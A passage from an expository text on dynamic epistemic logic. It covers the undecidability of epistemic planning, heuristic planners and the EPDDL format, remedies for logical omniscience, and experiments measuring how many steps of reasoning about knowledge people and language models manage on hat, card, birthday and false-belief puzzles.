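Achilleos translates each set of dominoes into a planning problem that has a plan exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The simplest version has one agent, with no conditions on its arrows. Two paths of worlds start from the actual world, one spelling the top string and the other the bottom string, with one digit per world. Each path ends in a small loop containing a 0-world and a 1-world, which supplies the digits for extending the path.

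A plan has two stages. The first has one action for each domino. The action for domino 3, for example, adds the domino's top half to one path using a chain of three events with preconditions "0", "1" and "1". The product update pairs these events with worlds from the loop, which gives three new worlds in a row that spell 011. Another event copies the loop, so that the longer path still ends in it. The same action adds the bottom half, 11, to the other path.

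One more action removes the loops and starts the second stage, which checks the strings from the end. The actions "remove 0" and "remove 1" each delete the last world of both paths if both worlds have that digit. If either has the wrong digit, the action leaves a mark showing that the plan has failed. The goal is for both paths to have no digits left and no such mark, after the plan has used at least one domino.

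For the dominoes above, the plan has 14 actions. It adds dominoes 1, 3, 2 and 3, starts the second stage and then removes the digits 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1.

This is hard to do with such weak preconditions. An event can test only the facts at a world and at the worlds one arrow away, and no event can change a fact. Each world therefore has arrows to marker worlds that show, for example, whether it is the last one on its path. Losing such an arrow marks failure. The loss is permanent because, without postconditions, an agent who knows a fact keeps knowing it after every action, and here the agent knows that a certain marker is absent.

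With S5 knowledge, an agent's arrows run in both directions, and a chain of them implies a direct arrow from its first world to its last. A path made of one agent's arrows would therefore become a single cell, in which every world is linked to every other. Achilleos avoids this by using two agents whose arrows alternate along the path, so the proof works under any of the usual conditions on the arrows, including those for knowledge and for belief.

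### Why one agent can be enough, or not

A single agent's planning problem is decidable if the agent has negative introspection, meaning that when it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. For an S5 agent, the model has no long paths that could spell a string. If the actions have no postconditions, they can only delete worlds. A model with ten worlds then allows at most nine useful actions, because at least one world must remain. Achilleos shows that the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed plan is easy to check, but finding one may take a long time.

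Without negative introspection, a single agent's arrows can form long paths, and the problem is undecidable again. This holds even if the agent has positive introspection and knows only truths.

These results show little about how hard a typical planning problem is, and Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of difficulty. Other restrictions do make the problem decidable, such as a limit on the length of the plan. With five actions and at most ten steps, a planner has to consider fewer than 13 million sequences.

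Another restriction is that no two events in an action can happen at the same world. Each world then has at most one successor after an update, so the model never grows. This restriction allows public announcements, but it rules out Ann's secret peek, which needs two copies of a world, and any private message that leaves others believing that nothing happened.

### What planners do in practice

Some planners limit how deeply beliefs can be nested and do not allow "or" inside a belief. With two agents and three basic facts, there are only 42 ways to put at most two belief operators in front of a fact or its negation. A program can treat each of these as an ordinary fact and give the problem to a fast classical planner. These limits rule out many epistemic goals, including Ann's in the card game, because "Bob knows that Ann knows whether his card is red" has an "or" inside Bob's knowledge.

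According to Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, planners that accept the full logic must do much more work than classical planners to update states and evaluate formulas in them, and they usually have little to guide their search. These problems compound each other, because ten possible actions at each step give 100 million sequences of eight, and the states can grow with every action.

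Briglia and colleagues try to guide the search with a heuristic, an estimate of how many actions separate a state from the nearest goal. Their planner, *deep*, explores the states with the lowest estimates first. The estimates come from a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that updates the numbers at each node of a graph using those of its neighbours. The network can take an epistemic state as input because the state is already a graph, with worlds as nodes and labelled arrows as edges.

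To train the network, the planner explores solvable problems and records how far each state is from a goal. Each state is a separate training example, so a single run can provide tens of thousands. The first version of the network received only the state as input, and its estimates were useful only for problems with the same goal. Briglia and colleagues therefore added the goal to the graph.

They also compared three ways of encoding a world as numbers. The most informative encoding lists which facts are true, but it needs more training data and is slower. The best results came from a hash, which gives each combination of facts a fixed number, even though two worlds that differ in one fact may get unrelated numbers.

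*deep* scaled better than the standard baselines in tests. The search can tolerate some wrong estimates because it only needs them to point in roughly the right direction. But the plan the search finds may not be the shortest, and a heuristic doesn't help show that no plan exists.

### A common language for planning problems

Planners have been difficult to compare because each handles a different part of the logic and uses its own input format, if it has one at all. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) proposes a common format, EPDDL, modelled on the standard language for classical planning. An EPDDL file describes the actions and a particular problem, and can also refer to a library of action types, such as public announcements or private changes of fact. The library also defines which part of the logic a planner has to support, so researchers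 can compare planners on the same part.

Burigana and Fabiano's running example is a version of Blocks World, a classic planning problem in which a mechanical arm moves one block at a time. Four blocks stand in three columns, with block 1 hidden under block 2. The goal is to have block 4 on block 1 and block 3 on block 2, which takes four moves:

1. block 2 onto block 3
2. block 4 onto block 1
3. block 2 into the empty column
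4. block 3 onto block 2

This plan is for someone who can see all the blocks. An agent watching through a camera directly above the table sees only the top block of each column. The agent considers three worlds possible, with block 1 under block 2, block 3 or block 4. The first move requires block 2 to be on top of block 1, which is true in only one of these worlds, so the agent cannot rely on the plan. It would first have to find out where block 1 is.

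EPDDL was the input language for the first International Epistemic Planning Competition, held in Dublin in the summer of 2026 as part of a long-running series of planning contests. The organisers tested the planners on problems the competitors had not seen. The number of correct solutions mattered most, then the range of problems a planner could handle, and then its use of time and memory. Second place went to DEPTH, another heuristic planner, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, an announcement by UVSQ, the French university where DEPTH's developer, Halim Djerroud, works.

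### Planning for someone who is wrong

A planner that uses ordinary Kripke models can give strange answers when the goal is to correct a false belief. Thielscher and Son note that there is no established theory of how such a model should change when an action reveals that an agent was wrong.

Suppose Anne has moved the marble from the basket to the box and wants Sally to believe that it is in the box. A truthful public announcement that it is there makes Sally believe everything, as the sleeping child did. The planner therefore reports success, even though Sally also believes that the marble is still in the basket.

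If the goal also required that Sally not believe the marble is in the basket, the announcement would no longer count as a solution. If it were the only available action, the planner would conclude that nobody can correct Sally's mistake. A planner that used plausibility models could solve the problem if Sally's ranking included a less plausible world where Anne had moved the marble.

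## Do people and language models reason as the logic describes?

People usually follow the logic for one or two steps of reasoning about what others know, and then start to make mistakes. Language models are less regular, since they can solve a long puzzle of a familiar kind and fail a short one of an unfamiliar kind. Agents in a Kripke model never make such mistakes, because the truth clause for K_a makes them logically omniscient.

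### Why the agents never miss a consequence

In this logic, an agent knows a formula exactly when it is true at every world the agent considers possible. If ψ follows from formulas the agent knows, then ψ is also true at all those worlds, so the agent knows ψ. Logical truths are true at every world, so the agent knows all of them.

The proof doesn't use any property of the arrows, so agents with KD45 beliefs are omniscient too, and so are agents without introspection. It is also common knowledge among the agents that each of them knows every consequence of what they know. If ψ follows from φ, then K_a φ → K_a ψ is true at every world of every model, so b knows it, a knows that b knows it, and so on.

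In 1950, Alan Turing wrote that the assumption that a mind immediately sees all the consequences of a fact is useful in many circumstances, but that people too easily forget it is false (quoted in Bayer and Renou, *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, 2016).

### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is to keep the logic and change what K means. In much of their work, Fagin and colleagues take K_a φ to mean that a's information implies φ, whether or not a has worked this out. Omniscience is then harmless, because in this sense anyone who has the rules of chess already has the information that determines whether White can force a win.

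This reading causes problems when agents learn from what others do. In the muddy children puzzle, nobody steps forward after the father's first request, and the update deletes the worlds where some child had enough information to know. But the children only see that nobody has worked out the answer. If the only muddy child is slow to work it out, the others delete the actual world. The solution assumes that the children use all their information and expect everyone else to do the same.

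In the 1980s, Fagin and Halpern proposed a different remedy, adding awareness to the model. At each world, the modeller lists the formulas that agent a is aware of. The agent knows φ explicitly if K_a φ is true and φ is on the list. An agent can then explicitly know p and p → q without explicitly knowing q, if q is not on its list. This works well for someone who lacks a concept, such as a person who has never heard of prime numbers, but less well for someone who has all the concepts and hasn't done the calculation. A player in a hat puzzle is aware of every hat and every other player, and may still not work out the colour of their own hat. The modeller can represent this failure by taking "my hat is red" off the list, but that doesn't explain it.

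Hintikka defended a remedy that adds impossible worlds. At an impossible world the modeller lists the true formulas without applying the truth clauses, so p and p → q can be true there while q is false. An agent who considers such a world possible can know p and p → q without knowing q. Logical truth still depends only on the ordinary worlds. But the lists can contain anything, so without further rules an agent might know "p and q" without knowing p, and nothing determines which formulas are true at an impossible world after an announcement.

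It is hard to add rules that exclude only the strange cases. Suppose we require that an agent never misses a consequence that takes one simple step. It then knows whatever it reaches in one step, so it also knows what it can reach in one more, and so on, which means it knows everything provable. If the agent may miss some easy inferences, the modeller has to decide which ones.

The argument fails if inference takes time. Suppose an agent accepts p, p → q and q → r. After one step of reasoning it also accepts q, and after two it accepts r. An agent with time for only one step never reaches r, although it makes no errors.

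*A Logical Analysis of Hanabi* applies this idea to a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Each card is white, green, yellow, blue or red. Suppose a player knows that one of their cards is not white, green or yellow, and then learns that it is not blue. An ordinary update would immediately make the player know that it is red. The paper instead represents this last inference as a separate action, after which the player knows whether the card is red. The modeller can let players repeat the action until nothing more follows, or limit the number of steps.

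This remedy fits limited reasoners best, because it predicts that they solve short problems and fail long ones. But the modeller has to run experiments to determine what counts as one step and how many steps an agent can take.

### How many steps people manage

Economists study this with the dirty faces game, a version of the muddy children puzzle. When Weber (2001) had people play it against one another, the groups did not behave as the theory predicts, although individuals came closer.

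Players may fail in this way because they cannot do the reasoning, or because they can but doubt that the others can. The evidence on the second cause conflicts. In *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, Bayer and Chan (2009) changed the rules to reduce players' uncertainty about one another, and players in groups of three then followed the theory more often. Bayer and Chan concluded that a considerable part of the failure comes from a lack of common knowledge that everyone is rational. But Grehl and Tutić (2015) found that beliefs about the other players were irrelevant to how far people reasoned, and they estimated people's skill to be lower than earlier studies had.

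Bayer and Renou removed the second cause by replacing the other players with computers. Each of their 249 participants, mostly students, played with three computers that always gave the logically correct answer, and the instructions stressed this. All four players wore a red or a white hat and could see every hat but their own. The participant knew that at least one hat was red. In each round, all players chose between "red", "white" and "I cannot possibly know". To encourage participants to think hard, the researchers gave 120 of them a sum of money and took part of it away for each wrong answer. The other 129 faced only one puzzle each, and those who solved it entered a draw for large prizes.

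Someone who sees m red hats needs m + 1 steps of reasoning.

| Red hats the participant sees | Steps needed | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 75.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 44.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 39.9% |

On average, people managed two to three steps of reasoning, far more than Bayer and Renou had expected. Earlier studies had typically found one or two.

People solved four-step puzzles almost as often as three-step ones, and mostly the same people solved both. Perhaps they had found a general rule: if you see m red hats and nobody has named a colour after m rounds, your hat is red. Someone who uses this rule no longer has to think about what anyone knows. People also improved when they played the same puzzles again. Those who had wrongly answered "I cannot possibly know" solved the puzzle about half the time on the second attempt, even if nobody had told them they were wrong.

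Lin (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, compared two strategically equivalent versions of the dirty faces game. Ideal players would treat them alike, but people behaved significantly differently in the two, which is another reason to think that the form of the puzzle matters.

### A bounded version of the logic

In *Does Amy Know Ben Knows You Know Your Cards?*, Cedegao, Ham and Holliday (2021) used dynamic epistemic logic to model how people reason in a game called Aces and Eights. Three players each get two cards from a set of four aces and four eights, and each player sees the other players' cards but not their own. The remaining two cards lie face down. The players take turns announcing whether they know their own cards. The Kripke model for the deal has 19 worlds, and each announcement deletes some of them.

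Suppose the participant sees an ace and an eight in Amy's hand and two eights in Ben's. Since there are only four eights, the participant holds either two aces or an ace and an eight. Ben says he doesn't know his cards, the participant says the same, and then Amy says she knows hers.

To use this, the participant has to ask what Amy could have worked out in each case.

- If the participant holds two aces, Amy sees these and Ben's two eights. If she also held two aces, Ben would have seen four aces and known his cards. If she held two eights, the participant would have seen four eights and known theirs. Amy can therefore conclude that she holds one of each.
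- If the participant holds an ace and an eight, Amy cannot tell whether she holds two aces or one of each.

Amy knows her cards, so the participant must hold two aces. The participant had to reason about Amy's reasoning about what Ben and the participant would have known.

The researchers recruited 306 people online and analysed the 211 who passed their checks. Amy and Ben were computer players that never made mistakes. Participants played ten games, won 4.16 on average, and earned a bonus for each win.

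Cedegao and colleagues then compared several models of how people play. In the best one, the player starts with the worlds that fit the visible cards and adds only the worlds within a fixed number of arrows of them. This number is the player's level. The outermost worlds have no arrows of their own, so no announcement about what somebody knows can delete them. The player also deletes an excluded world only with some probability, and sometimes guesses. In the example above, a level-1 player thinks that Amy cannot know her cards in either world. Her announcement rules out both, so the player has to guess.

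Participants did significantly better in games that needed level 0 or 1 than in games that needed higher levels, but their performance did not differ significantly among levels 2, 3 and 4. The bounded model reproduced this drop, and a version without the limit on levels did not. The statistical case for the limit is not conclusive, because only one of the two standard measures for comparing models clearly favoured it. A model that combined perfect reasoning with occasional guesses fitted poorly.

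Minculescu, Top and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles*, object that the game has only four possible answers and that players can win many of the harder games by saying "I don't know". They used puzzles with twelve possible answers, based on a well-known one called "Cheryl's Birthday". Cheryl gives her friends Albert and Bernard ten possible dates:

- May 17 and 18
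- June 14
- July 16 and 18
- August 15, 16 and 17
- September 14 and 15

She tells only Albert the month and only Bernard the day. Albert says he doesn't know her birthday, which rules out June, because June has only one possible date. Bernard says he didn't know at first but now does. The 14th is the only day that became unique when June was ruled out, so the birthday is September 14.

This puzzle is second-order because the solver has to take the point of view of Bernard, who is taking Albert's. The fourth-order puzzle starts with Bernard saying, "I know that you know that I don't know". The participants were 49 bachelor's students, who could use pen and paper. The analysis covers the 42 who finished all eight puzzles.

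| Order of the puzzle | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82.1% | 131 seconds |
| Second | 51.2% | 194 seconds |
| Third | 34.5% | 258 seconds |
| Fourth | 2.4% | 262 seconds |

At the fourth order, two of 84 answers were right, fewer than random guessing would give. Minculescu and colleagues warn that higher-order puzzles also have more complicated dialogue and take more reasoning steps, so the results could partly reflect demands on working memory.

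The studies count depth differently, so "four steps" with hats and "fourth order" with birthdays are not equally difficult. In all of them, most people solve problems that need one step, and fewer than half solve those that need three. Beyond three steps, people succeed at a reasonable rate only in the hat puzzle, where one rule covers every case.

People also make the opposite mistake and attribute too much knowledge to others. In a second study, De Freitas and colleagues showed 57 participants animated videos of two security guards in a library who both see a student spill coffee. When the guards could not see each other, neither had reason to think that the other knew. Participants were still 30 to 36 per cent confident that a guard held beliefs about the other's beliefs, and 17.5 per cent agreed that even a belief with 18 levels was justified, compared with 89.5 per cent when the guards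 could see each other. Two of the three researchers made this kind of mistake while designing the studies, and the third noticed it.

### Language models and hat puzzles

Researchers have tested language models on the same kinds of puzzle. In an early example, *MindGames* (Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould, 2023), models did poorly on the muddy children puzzle. Newer models do much better, but published solutions are easy to find, so the models could have learned the answer pattern in training.

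Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to distinguish reasoning from pattern recognition. They gave nine models 1,400 puzzles with ten agents each, based on seven stories. Three of the stories are classics, including the muddy children, and the researchers invented the other four, such as one about gymnasts who have or have not reached a final. In half of the puzzles each agent sees all the others, and in the other half who sees whom is random.

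Suppose everyone sees everyone else, and k agents have the property. If the announcement is that at least q do, those who have it know that they do in round k − q + 1, and the rest find out that they don't one round later. With partial views there is no such simple formula. A solver has to go through the remaining worlds after each round, work out who would know their own state in each, and delete every world that doesn't match the agents' answers.

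An example with three children shows how the familiar pattern fails. Their father announces that at least two are muddy. In one version, each child sees both others. In the other, a sees only b, b sees only c, and c sees only a.

| World | Who knows in round 1 with full views | Who knows in round 1 with partial views |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | a and b | b |
| 101 | a and c | a |
| 011 | b and c | c |
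| 111 | nobody | nobody |

At 110, where a and b are muddy and c is clean, a sees only that b is muddy. That is also true at 011 and 111, so a has to wait for b's answer. A solver who applies the usual rule to partial views will wrongly say that a knows at once.

The model always played one of the ten agents. It read the observations and all earlier answers, then had to say whether it had the property. The question came in the first round in which the agent could know, so "I don't know" was always wrong. The table gives macro F1 scores, which average how well a model does on puzzles whose answer is yes and on those whose answer is no. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing between yes and no would score about 0.5.

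| Model | Classic stories, full views | New stories, full views | Classic stories, partial views | New stories, partial views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

When views were full, these models scored almost the same on new stories as on the classics, so they had not simply memorised the classics' wording. With partial views, the best scores were only a little better than guessing. Scores far below 0.5 probably mean that a model often answered "I don't know". GPT-5 did better on the new stories than on the classics, and Gabay and colleagues suggest that the familiar stories triggered misleading associations.

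Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar structures and have limited ability to deduce what agents know. Their results support this, but partial views also make the calculation longer. The number of worlds is unlikely to be the obstacle, because all the puzzles with partial views start from the announcement that at least eight of the ten agents have the property, which leaves only 56 worlds.

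The other five models scored between 46 and 52 per cent on the muddy children puzzle with full views, where guessing gives 50, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. One of them was Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than the other four. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, which probably lowered the scores of models that did not reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 46 per cent is therefore weak evidence of what it could do with time to reason.

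### Language models and stories about beliefs

Other tests use false-belief stories like Sally and Anne's. The questions in one set, Hi-ToM, range from where an object really is (order zero) to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is (order four).

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, used dynamic epistemic logic to train a checker for such stories. They generated 20,000 stories with questions, and a program computed the correct beliefs after each event using action models and the product update. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step solutions, some right and some wrong. The researchers labelled each step by comparing it with the program's result, and trained a second model, the checker, to predict these labels. A small model then answers a question up to 1,024 times, the checker scores the steps of each attempt, and the system picks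 the answer with the highest total score.

With the checker, Llama3.2-3B's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 47.4 to 81.0 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's from 75.1 to 84.5 per cent. Taking the most common answer without the checker did not help, so the gain came from judging the steps. The small models themselves did not change, and the result shows only that their attempts often included a correct solution. The figures may overstate the gain because the training stories came from the same generator as the test, and because Wu and colleagues report the best of four ways of combining the scores for each question.

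In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) improved a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, without any training. Their method, RecToM, has the model convert the story into a list of events and the resulting states. To find what Alice thinks Bob believes, the model first constructs the story as Alice saw it, keeping her old beliefs wherever she missed an event. It then constructs Bob's view from Alice's version alone and finds where the object ends up in it.

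| Order of the question | Llama3.2-3B alone | Llama3.2-3B with the checker | GPT-5.4 reasoning step by step | GPT-5.4 with RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 80.0% | 88.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 37.0% | 82.5% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Overall | 47.4% | 81.0% | 77.8% | 100% |

The students did steadily worse on the birthday puzzles as the questions got deeper, whereas GPT-5.4 did worst on second-order questions. It could do the necessary reasoning, since it answered every question correctly when it had to build the perspectives explicitly. It still scored 100 per cent when the researchers let it carry out all the updates itself, but 93 per cent when it kept only a list of observed events, without the states.

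Constructing one perspective inside another is like following one character's arrow in a Kripke model and then another's. Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting notion of belief satisfies KD45. However, each perspective contains a single state, so characters can have false beliefs but can't be undecided. The same was true in the story of Sally at the window, where each agent had exactly one arrow from each world.

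Real interactions also require acting on what others know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy has a profession. If one is a pilot and the other a chef, the words might be "cockpit", "recipe", "checklist" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows whose profession, and the prompt tells both copies exactly what each of them knows.

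| Who knows the other's profession | Word both should choose |
|---|---|
| both | the one that fits both professions, "checklist" |
| only the pilot | the chef's word, "recipe" |
| neither | the neutral word, "house" |

Rocca and colleagues played 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected words almost every time in the first two cases. Most other models, which were smaller, did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games when one copy knew more than the other. When neither knew, Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider the other player's knowledge. Models often treated their own private knowledge as if both players had it, which resembles the mistake people made about the security guards. The comparison may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro a little, because the researchers also used it to write the scenarios and classify the errors.

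Language models can also lose track of what someone used to believe. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested six older or smaller models on conversations in which a speaker learns something and changes their mind. The models were good at identifying the speaker's current belief but much worse at recalling the earlier one. In dynamic epistemic logic both beliefs are equally easy to identify, because the earlier belief is what holds in the epistemic model before the update.

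Developers have released stronger models since all of these tests, so the scores do not measure the best current systems. They still show that a model's success on one kind of puzzle is weak evidence of how it will do on another, and that its score can depend heavily on how researchers pose the question.

### Does a right answer show that a system tracks possible worlds?

A single right answer doesn't show that a person or model reasons as the logic describes, because there are often several ways to reach it. In the hat puzzle, a player can delete worlds, use the formula for the round or guess. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) survey the tests in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* and describe one safeguard, asking several related questions about the same story. Some models answer one correctly and fail others, a pattern researchers call illusory theory of mind. Some tests therefore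 count a story as solved only if a model answers every question about it correctly.

Wu and colleagues set a stricter standard. They accept that a model is reasoning about beliefs only if it correctly derives the beliefs after each event, because otherwise it may have guessed the final answer. However, a written solution may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The standard is also too narrow if it requires a particular method. The solver that Gabay and colleagues wrote to mark their puzzles uses the formula when views are full, and the model checker SMCDEL evaluates formulas about knowledge without listing any worlds. Both give exactly the answers that the possible worlds determine.

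A more useful test is therefore whether a system's answers match the Kripke model on every question, including those where no shortcut works. Bisimulation makes this test precise for finite models, where two situations that agree on every formula built with K operators are bisimilar. A system that answered all such questions correctly would have all the information in the model that these formulas can express, however it stored that information.

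No finite test can cover every question. Hi-ToM stops at four levels of belief, but a situation can match common knowledge up to the seventeenth level and still differ from it, as in the example of the two generals. Deeper questions alone would not show that a model reasons as the logic describes, because a method that keeps one state per character can answer questions of any depth about who is mistaken, but cannot represent a child who is unsure whether their own forehead is muddy.
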